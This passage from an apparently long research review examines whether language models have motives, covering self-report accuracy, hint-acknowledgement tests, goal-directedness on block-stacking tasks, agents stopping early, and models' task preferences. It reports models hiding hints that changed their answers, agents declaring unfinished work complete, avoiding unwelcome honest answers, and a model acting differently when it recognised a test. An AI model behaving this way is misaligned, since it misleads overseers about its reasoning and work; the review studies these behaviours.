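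After training, the models' choices followed the planted weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the models gave reports that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports were not just guesses about what most people want in a flat.

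The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for characters without planted preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing cereal, where the model used its own idea of what the character would like. For these characters, the increase was from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

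A follow-up, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, traced how accurate reports develop. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same kind of choices. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the new preferences accurately. It learned to choose long before it learned to report:

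| Training steps | Choices against planted weights (correlation) | Reports against choices (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nothing in the training rewarded accurate reports. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the information about preferences lay five or six layers earlier in the later version. They hypothesize that a model can describe a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. To test this, they used a 14-billion-parameter model that had given inaccurate reports when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

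They also tested whether an accurate report and a choice have the same cause inside the model. They trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each, so that both models in a pair chose well but only one reported accurately. They then scored how much each part of the trained changes contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. This suggests that accurate reports and choices often draw on the same stored preference, but the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

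It is less clear that the preference belongs to the model, because in both studies the model chose on behalf of a character. It may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings and inferred his motive from that, as a reader could, rather than reporting a motive of its own.

An accurate report also does not show that a model introspected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires two things. The report must depend on inner states that nobody could infer from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just use them. They say that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for the first condition, but that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than live monitoring.

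Their own experiment shows why the second condition matters. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had earlier altered Claude's activations to introduce a concept, and Claude sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Even then, the models often said that someone had altered their activations. They seem to have noticed that something was unusual without knowing what.

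### Hints that change the answer

Models that write out their reasoning give reasons without being asked, and researchers have tested these by planting hints. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they start with open-ended questions that a model answers correctly, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They look only at cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because there the hint almost certainly made the difference. The score is

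acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all switched answers

If 40 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 10 of them, the rate is 25 percent.

The rate at which models acknowledge hints varies widely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates in more recent tests, but the figure depends on the scoring method. It was 69.7 percent with one automated judge and 82.6 percent with another method. The two results differed most, by 43 percentage points, for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

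These tests may show written reasoning at its least reliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. In these tests, a hint supplies the answer, so the model doesn't need to work it out, and the reasoning it writes may have little effect on its answer.

But models also leave out of their explanations causes that researchers didn't plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. The show's position in the list mattered most, although its fame is an obvious explanation. The model picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was moved to the end. The chain of thought didn't mention the show's position, just as Nisbett and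 Wilson's shoppers never mentioned where the stockings lay on the table.

### What a mismatch can mean

When a model's report doesn't match what it does, the model may have no motive for the report to describe. This is most plausible when its behaviour is also unstable, as with the medical decisions that changed when the prompt repeated the model's own estimate. It is less plausible when choices in one setting predict choices in another, as they did in the games, or when advice is as consistent as Taubenfeld and colleagues found.

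A model can also have preferences it can't report. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose according to its planted preferences but couldn't describe them. A poor report is therefore not good evidence that a model has no preferences.

Another explanation is that post-training teaches models how to talk about themselves. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their answers varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. A good assistant would be expected to describe itself this way, regardless of how it behaves in a card game. Post-training may also affect how models report their reasons. *Lie to Me* reports that models often acknowledged a hint in their private reasoning but left it out of the answer that users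 see. Poor self-knowledge doesn't explain those omissions, because the models had the information. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuned models struggled to state factors they had correctly identified as influential, even when asked to explain their decisions.

Finally, the mismatch may come from the questions. A model that says people care about looks and then picks the richer partner has not misreported its own preferences, because it was describing other people's. Questionnaires written for people also ask about bodies and feelings that a model may not have. But bad questions can't explain all of the mismatch. Taubenfeld and colleagues removed such items and matched the rest to the scenarios, and self-reports still predicted advice poorly.

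### Is the gap larger than in people?

These studies don't show whether models' reports of their traits match their behavior as closely as people's do. Han and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research and compared only the direction of each link between trait and behavior, not its strength. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people which action was better, but compared questionnaire answers with advice only for the models. People's reports can also be almost unrelated to what they do, just as the motives they report can be almost unrelated to those in the stories they tell.

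Models and people can be compared more closely on how accurately they report the weights behind their choices. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that trained models do this about as accurately as people, since the models' correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But those models had practised reporting, unlike the people. Without practice, and with preferences nobody had planted, the models reached only 0.46 and 0.40, while people reached 0.57 even in the film study, where they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. On that comparison, the gap between reports and choices was larger in models, at least in two models from 2024.

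People and models weren't tested under the same conditions, though. People described choices they had just made, while the models answered in a new conversation with no record of their choices. People also described their own tastes, while the models described Macbeth's or Jean Valjean's.

A better test would give people and models the same options and have both report their weights before seeing a summary of their choices. Both should carry out some of those choices. A model, for example, could do the task it picks. Researchers could also add outside observers, as Morris and colleagues did. For a model, the observer would be a different model of similar ability that sees its choices. If the observer estimated the weights just as accurately, the model's report would not require any special self-knowledge.

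Unlike with people, researchers could reverse a model's planted preference by training it further on choices alone. A model that knows its preferences should then report the new one. If it kept reporting the old one while choosing by the new one, it would be repeating something it had learned to say about itself.

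## Do models use their full ability for the goals they are given?

A model can get a poor result because it lacks ability or because it isn't using its full ability. Nahum and colleagues collected effort ratings, but these did little to distinguish between the two explanations.

A running coach can get around this problem by timing a runner on hills and on the flat, working out how fast she should finish a hilly ten-kilometre race, and comparing that with her actual time. If she finishes ten minutes slower than predicted, she may not have run as hard as she could. But she may also be unable to keep up her training pace for a whole race, or she may have been saving energy for something else.

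Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied the coach's method to models. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full ability − random return)

The return is the result on the task, such as the height of a tower. In an invented example, a model has to stack the two tallest of several blocks. Towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres. Given how accurately the model measures blocks, its towers should average 17.5 centimetres, but they average 17. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A second model measures less accurately, so its towers should average 16.5 centimetres. They do, so it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter than the first model's. A score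 of 0 means a model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability.

Earlier definitions mostly didn't separate effort from ability. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call behaviour goal-directed if it looks nearly optimal for earning rewards that few situations offer, because earning those usually requires planning ahead. They trained a classifier to recognise such behaviour in small artificial environments. They also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model, some with feedback on one token of each text and others with feedback on every token. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their activations, with some errors, even when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the two kinds of training affect activations differently, but it doesn't measure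 how hard either copy tries.

### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues gave models building tasks in a simulated world described in text. Each task has three, four or five blocks, between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model names an action, such as measuring block a or stacking it on block b, and the program returns the result. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. The instructions explain that repeated readings help and are unlimited.

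| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
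| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, the program replaces about a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to about a fifth of its replies.

The hardest part is working out what a model could achieve at full ability. For the information-gathering task, the researchers did this in four steps:

1. They repeatedly asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors.
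2. A simulation took the blocks from a real attempt at the tower task and added one of those errors, picked at random, to each block's true height.
3. The simulation stacked the two blocks that now seemed tallest and recorded the tower's true height.
4. It did this 10,000 times, and the average was the return at full ability.

The eight models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each tried every task 30 times with each number of blocks. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

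### Cutting corners on measurement

Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers can't be certain that either fell short. The main weakness was measuring, where every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably take several readings, but then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built poor towers. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be.

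Taking fewer readings isn't always a sign of low effort. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, identified the two that were probably tallest, and measured only those again, three times each. It built the tallest tower possible, so measuring the other two more carefully couldn't have improved the result. A model doesn't lose points for skipping such readings, because the score depends on the height of the tower, not the number of readings. Most models still built shorter towers than their measuring ability should have allowed.

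Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models in the larger plan-and-execute task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the larger task, but only about as many as their separately measured abilities predicted.

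The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the four tasks use the same blocks and share many subtasks, and the researchers say that establishing that stability would take hundreds of tasks in many domains.

### Persistence and urging

Two other tests resemble tests of human persistence. In one, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. The models that kept rebuilding were mostly those with high goal-directedness, although the Gemini models were exceptions. In the other test, the researchers counted how many readings a model took of a single block, where each new reading adds less information than the one before. The models' ranking on this test also matched their ranking on goal-directedness,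 except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the second test, weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, a problem that tests of people don't have. A model that takes dozens of readings may therefore be careful, or it may be unable to stop. The researchers compared medians because a few very long runs barely affect them. The pattern was much weaker when they used averages.

Everitt and colleagues did not test people. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a potion-brewing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They found that most models either kept using one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, while people gradually explored. So sticking with a goal doesn't by itself make a model human-like.

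The researchers also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability predicted. In Nahum and colleagues' study, by contrast, motivating prefixes usually made the work worse. One possible reason is that extra effort has an obvious use in the block task, where measuring a block again improves the estimate of its height, while adding a paragraph to a story doesn't necessarily improve it.

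### Do the subtasks reveal full ability?

The formula works only if models do their best on the subtasks, and that is doubtful. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash only had to estimate the height of a single block and could take as many readings as it liked. It took three and answered 9.26 centimetres, when the true height was 9.46. More readings would probably have brought it closer. So a score of 1 means that a model tried as hard on the larger task as on the subtasks, where it may not have tried very hard. A model that always took two careless readings per block could score 1.

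The persistence test has the same problem. The researchers treat the number of readings a model takes of a single block as a sign of persistence, and the errors from that same task as a sign of ability. Models that took more readings should have estimated the block's height better, which raised the standard for their towers and should have lowered their scores. They mostly scored higher anyway, which if anything makes the researchers' ranking more convincing.

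A model may also be able to do every step but not combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures this compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer who sang a song and where that singer was born, but fail when asked where the singer of the song was born.

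*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in six small models by giving them the answers to some of the steps. In its example, a model can't work out how much Janet earns from selling eggs. It still fails when given the number of eggs she uses, but succeeds when also given the number left to sell, which shows that it can multiply but can't subtract and then multiply. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes the same problem in larger tasks, where agents often fail the whole task even though they carry out most of the individual actions correctly. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, this inability would look like a lack of effort.

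Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, though on three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more readings and then didn't, which an inability to combine steps can't easily explain. That inability could more plausibly explain GPT-4o's trouble with building, which it had to do while handling the rest of the task.

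The researchers also checked whether the models did worse only because the conversations were longer. They led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asked for the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the whole task themselves, even though the conversation was at least as long. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash on the combined task with four or more blocks. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall in these models. But leading a model through the steps also saves it from organising them, so the check doesn't rule out a compositionality gap.

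### Competing goals in the background

Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring blocks many times. They compare this to how people and animals weigh any goal against saving energy. In their view, this reason for doing less doesn't matter for the score, which measures how much a model does for the goal in the prompt.

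Whether a model tends to stop early matters a lot for interpreting its goal-directedness score. Suppose a model tends to stop after about ten measurements. It will measure a single block ten times, but each of five blocks only twice. Its score would then fall on the larger task even if its motivation to get the heights right were unchanged. The check on conversation length is evidence against a fixed limit on the whole conversation, since the Gemini models worked well in long ones. It doesn't rule out a tendency to finish each request quickly, because the check made every block a separate request.

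Another background aim is to consult the user. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tested coding agents on writing whole software projects. GPT-5 left 84.5 percent of its projects unfinished, often because it stopped to ask whether it should continue, while Claude Sonnet 4 left 1.9 percent. Asking is sensible when a user is there to answer, but an automated test has no user, so stopping to ask looks like giving up.

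In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse runs through a maze towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and how well it seems to be doing depends on which. Likewise, a model that stops measuring early may be doing badly at building the tallest tower or very well at building a fairly tall tower quickly. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system.

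This is a strong objection to using the score to discover a model's actual goals. It is weaker against Everitt and colleagues' narrower question, because the prompt states the goal and the score measures how much of its ability the model uses to pursue it. Researchers could also reduce the ambiguity by varying the background aims, for instance by telling a model that length doesn't matter or by penalizing it for each reading.

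### Newer models stop early

Newer models appear to have no published results on the block tasks. Two of the 2025 models were already close to full marks, so the tasks may not distinguish between stronger ones. But there is similar evidence from much longer tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66 percent of runs, the agent chose to stop, and in half of those runs it had used less than a third of its time.

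| Model | Median share of time used (%) | Rank by progress per hour allowed | Rank by progress per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95 | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 4 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 made the fastest progress while they worked, but they finished near the bottom because they worked so little. The last column favors models that stop early, since progress is usually fastest at the start. But the two models still ranked first and third when every model was compared over the same early period, from 5 to 20 percent of the time limit.

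Zheng and colleagues tested whether the agents had stopped too soon by comparing each early stop with other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score and were still going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, they gained 7.2. This comparison estimates unused ability better than adding up subtasks does, because it shows what the same model achieved on the whole task. The runs that continued may have had more promising ideas, but matching them more closely on recent progress didn't remove the gain on AutoLab.

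Models can leave ability unused for reasons other than low motivation. When the agents chose to stop, their final messages described the work as complete 87 percent of the time. They tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. They may have wrongly believed they were finished, or post-training may have taught them to hand over their work as soon as they had a result.

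Outside intervention can make an agent keep working when it would otherwise stop. Zheng and colleagues report that in three selected runs in *Infrathon* (2026), scores rose by 7 to 25 percent after an automatic prompt told agents to continue when they had declared themselves finished. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle for the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass, even with a reworded prompt. A control program made it search further, but in one run the agent still kept its original method, so stopping early would have led to the same choice.

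### An agent with the wrong map

An agent that moves away from its goal may not be trying to reach it, or may be mistaken about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent's activations as well as its behaviour to tell these apart. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time towards a goal on a grid, which it could see in full as text. On the smallest grids, 97 percent of its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79 percent on the largest grids and 67 percent in mazes.

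The researchers then reflected, rotated, or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, without making the grids harder. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right.

Objects that looked like goals did affect the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress. If so, collecting keys would be another background aim.

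In a third layout, with two equally short routes, the agent took the key in 67 percent of runs. However, taking the key didn't make the journey longer, and the agent might have preferred the route with the key even if the key hadn't been there. It reached the goal only slightly less often with the key present (71 percent of runs) than without it (76 percent).

To find out how the agent represented the grid's layout, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations to identify what each square contained. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified 39 percent of squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 76 percent. The resulting maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

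On average, 58 percent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct, though this fell to 37 percent in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often a random wrong move would pass the same test, since in open areas two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. Overall, the true grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the decoded map captures only part of the information the agent had.

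The activations also contained information about the agent's plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66 percent of the time, up from 42 percent before. Longer plans were easier to read before the model reasoned than afterward. Before reasoning, a probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

There is little evidence yet that the agent uses what the probes detect. The researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Its choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once.

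The researchers also hid parts of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1 then both went back over ground they had already explored and headed for dead ends they had already seen. The researchers suspect that the models had never trained on similar problems, though an observer might think they weren't trying.

### What a high score would mean

A high goal-directedness score would not be evidence for or against the first view, that motivation means working out what people want. A model could build perfect block towers without understanding why anyone would want one, or build them carelessly despite understanding people very well.

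The second view requires a model's reports, choices and effort to be consistent with one another, and the score measures only effort. But the score could provide better evidence than Nahum and colleagues' judge. Researchers could ask a model how motivated it is to build a tower, then see whether higher ratings go with more careful measuring and taller towers.

The third view, that any motives belong to a character, raises the question of whether the score measures the character's effort or the model's. Everitt and colleagues tested the models only as ordinary agents. Repeating the tasks with the slacker persona from the probing experiments on Gemma and Qwen could help answer this. If the slacker took fewer readings although the model's measuring ability was unchanged, the effort would depend on the character. If it worked just as carefully, that would suggest either that something behind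 the persona sets the level of effort or that the persona was too shallow to affect the work.

The score is closest to the fourth view, on which a preference must change how hard a model works. But a simple program that measured every block a thousand times and stacked the two tallest would score 1, and few people would say it wanted a tall tower. A model that scored 1 whatever the tower was for would be no better evidence of a motive, because its preferences would make no difference to its effort. The evidence would be stronger if a model scored 0.95 when the tower raised money for a cause it liked and 0.7 when the money went to one it disliked.

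## What do models choose when the choice is left to them?

In the block experiments, researchers gave the models a goal. People with a free morning decide for themselves what to do, as the runner did, and much of what we call motivation shows in such decisions. To find out whether models do anything similar, researchers have to let them choose and look for a pattern in what they pick.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied the choices of 20 models from ten developers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three tests, each model saw two tasks, named one on the first line of its reply and then had to start the task it had named. Many earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer.

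### Dull work and creative work

In the first test, each model chose between two versions of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. The dull tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, writing metaphors for abstract nouns such as "regret", and inventing joke meanings for acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. A model might choose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40, or between writing 4 metaphors and writing 8. Each model made 900 of these choices.

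A model that picks the shorter list may just be keeping its answers short. Wang and colleagues therefore compared dull and creative tasks that took the same number of tokens, including any tokens the model spent on reasoning. They estimated how often the model picked the shorter version of each kind of task, averaged over a range of lengths, and subtracted the creative average from the dull one. If a model took the shorter version of dull tasks 80 percent of the time and of creative tasks 55 percent of the time, the difference would be 0.25.

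Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was dull, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second correlation could be chance with so few models.

In the reasoning models, the gap grew because the more capable ones chose the shorter dull task and the longer creative task more often. The shift toward longer creative tasks is relevant to the fourth view, that a motive must affect how hard a model works. A model that writes 32 metaphors when it could have written 16 is doing extra work that nobody asked for. A belief that longer answers are more helpful doesn't explain this well, because it should lead the model to choose longer lists of temperatures too.

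Models may avoid the dull tasks because of the risk of error rather than boredom. Unlike the creative tasks, the dull ones all have right answers. The prompt also told models not to show any working, so every extra temperature was another chance to make a mistake, while a weak crossword clue is not strictly an error. More capable models may be better at anticipating their mistakes, which would also explain why the gap grows. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding dull tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a word.

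### Which questions models prefer to answer

In the second test, models chose which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions fell into ten categories, and 180 of them were real questions from Quora on topics such as relationships, troubleshooting and products to buy. Wang and colleagues call the other 20 "leisure" questions. They made these by letting models write on topics of their choice, then having a language model invent a question that each text could answer. For example, an essay on mushrooms led to a casually worded question about what makes fungi so special.

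The researchers converted the choices into Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. If one option is *d* points ahead of another, the chance of choosing it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model's favourite and least favourite categories were typically 600 points apart, which means a 97 percent chance that it would choose the favourite over the other. Nearly every model liked leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept and troubleshooting. All 20 models disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements.

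A larger set of 514 questions let the researchers estimate the effect of one feature while holding 14 others constant:

| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo) | Chance of choosing it over a question without the feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76 |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33 |
| The honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14 |
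| Obscene | −463 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues call the third result covert sycophancy. They suggest that these models avoid questions that would require them to disappoint someone, whereas older models flattered users openly. The term may be too strong, because the test required a model to leave one of the questions unanswered anyway, and the model hid nothing.

Another weakness is that language models labeled which questions had these features, and they agreed only moderately on which honest answers would be unwelcome. The main analysis used each model's own labels to explain its choices. The aversion was stronger with a model's own labels than with the majority's, and the researchers took this as further evidence that models avoid what they themselves see as awkward. But a model reluctant to answer a question for some other reason might label it as awkward because of that reluctance.

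The effects of helpfulness and harm match what developers find in their own models. Anthropic reports task preferences in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview's preferences by comparing 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the test, the best predictors of the model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Its choices followed difficulty more closely than any other model's in the comparison. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work that it could explore on its own. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that the section on model welfare "contained few surprises".

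### Choosing between jobs, and how steady the choices are

The third test used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments. Models favored professional, scientific and technical work most and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance. The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose.

The typical correlation between two models' rankings was lower for industries (0.53) than for question categories (0.79). Models of similar strength tended to produce similar rankings.

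Some choices depended more on the order of the tasks than on the tasks themselves. When two tasks were otherwise equally attractive, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second. Models that reason had much smaller biases, perhaps because they considered both options before answering. Wang and colleagues statistically removed this bias from the Elo scores.

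They didn't remove position bias when they checked for circular preferences, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models had fewer of these among the questions (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was still −0.60 without the models most biased by position. Among the jobs, it shrank to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. So it is fairly clear that more capable models choose more consistently between questions, but not between jobs.

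Preferences that are consistent within one test can also change when the test changes. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently when they answered freely than when they had to use a fixed format. The two models mostly agreed on whether a task was good or bad, but not on how good or bad.

### Free time

People with free time don't usually pick from two options, so Wang and colleagues asked each model to write 20 texts about anything, in any form. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 texts (84 percent) as contemplative. The next most common labels, "whimsical" and "lyrical", covered 36 texts between them. Memory was the most common theme, followed by attention, and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. Few models wrote anything instructive, although users mostly ask them for instructive text.

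The models were much less alike when they had tools. In another 20 sessions per model, the researchers told the model it had some free time and gave it a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more turns and explored more topics. Weaker ones often got confused by the tools and stopped early, so some of the variety reflects differences in ability rather than preference.

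A model left alone may not be doing what it likes. An invitation to write about anything at all is unusual, and people often respond to one with a reflective essay. A model could also suspect a test and write what makes it look thoughtful. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less in their forced choices, where no answer is obviously right and the model has to do the work. But their prompts for questions and jobs asked outright which option the model preferred, which invites an answer in character. Newer models may be even harder to observe without their noticing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognise a test and let that affect what it did.

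### What people and a model invent to pass the time

Wang and colleagues did not give their tests to people. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) did compare a model with people, but on inventing activities rather than choosing them. They asked 176 adults to imagine a room with 25 or 32 household objects and to think of ways to pass the time with them. The list of what was in the room included another person for half the participants and a mannequin for the rest. Each participant invented at least three activities, each with a goal and a way of keeping score, and filled in questionnaires about their values and style of thinking.

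GPT-4o did the same task in two versions, one with only the instructions and one that also included a particular participant's values and thinking style.

| Share of activities (%) | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32 | 3 | 5 |
| Playing music | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Involving someone else, when a person was in the room | 58 | 29 | 24 |

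People proposed pillow fights and guessing games. GPT-4o tended to propose music and writing, and when it was given a profile, 74 percent of its activities were mental or artistic. Seventy-five other people rated the activities without knowing who had invented them. They rated the ones GPT-4o invented with a profile as more mentally demanding, less physical, more novel and more fun than people's. The comparison of novelty and fun may favour the model, because the raters saw every activity people had invented but only the first that GPT-4o produced for each profile, and people's later ideas may have been weaker.

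Lu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. GPT-4o knows objects such as pillows only from descriptions, not from use. It also has no drive for company, and telling it about a person's values doesn't give it one. Among the human participants, those whose values were more open to change invented activities that raters found more novel and more fun. The paper gives no figure for whether GPT-4o's activities also varied with how open to change the person in the profile was. It therefore shows that a profile didn't make GPT-4o's activities typical of people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the profile.

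The researchers also suggest that post-training plays a part, because people who rate a model's answers prefer lively ideas to resting or tidying up. If so, the apparent lack of a motive may partly be a learned habit of giving interesting answers. The study tested only one model, from 2024.

### Who the work is for

People often care less about what a job involves than about who it helps. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (*Social Priors*, October 2026) used Wang and colleagues' method to test this in language models. They took 60 tasks, half creative and half dull, and varied who would benefit: the user might need the result, someone else might use it, the model might be doing it for its own interest, or nobody would ever read it. They then fitted a utility for each beneficiary from 2,272 comparisons per model, controlling for how dull the task was.

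The researchers had also trained copies of the model, Qwen3-32B, on made-up articles and forum threads about why people use chatbots. In one set, most users wanted to exploit others. Converted into percentages, the differences in utility imply these choices between tasks that are otherwise equally attractive:

| The model chooses to help the user over | Original model (%) | After training on exploitative users (%) |
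|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 83 | 54 |
| Itself | 94 | 71 |
| Nobody | 95 | 80 |

The original Qwen strongly prefers working for a user to working for itself. This suggests a different reading of why models chose "leisure" questions. Each was still written as a question from someone who wanted an answer, so models that chose them were choosing a subject rather than time off.

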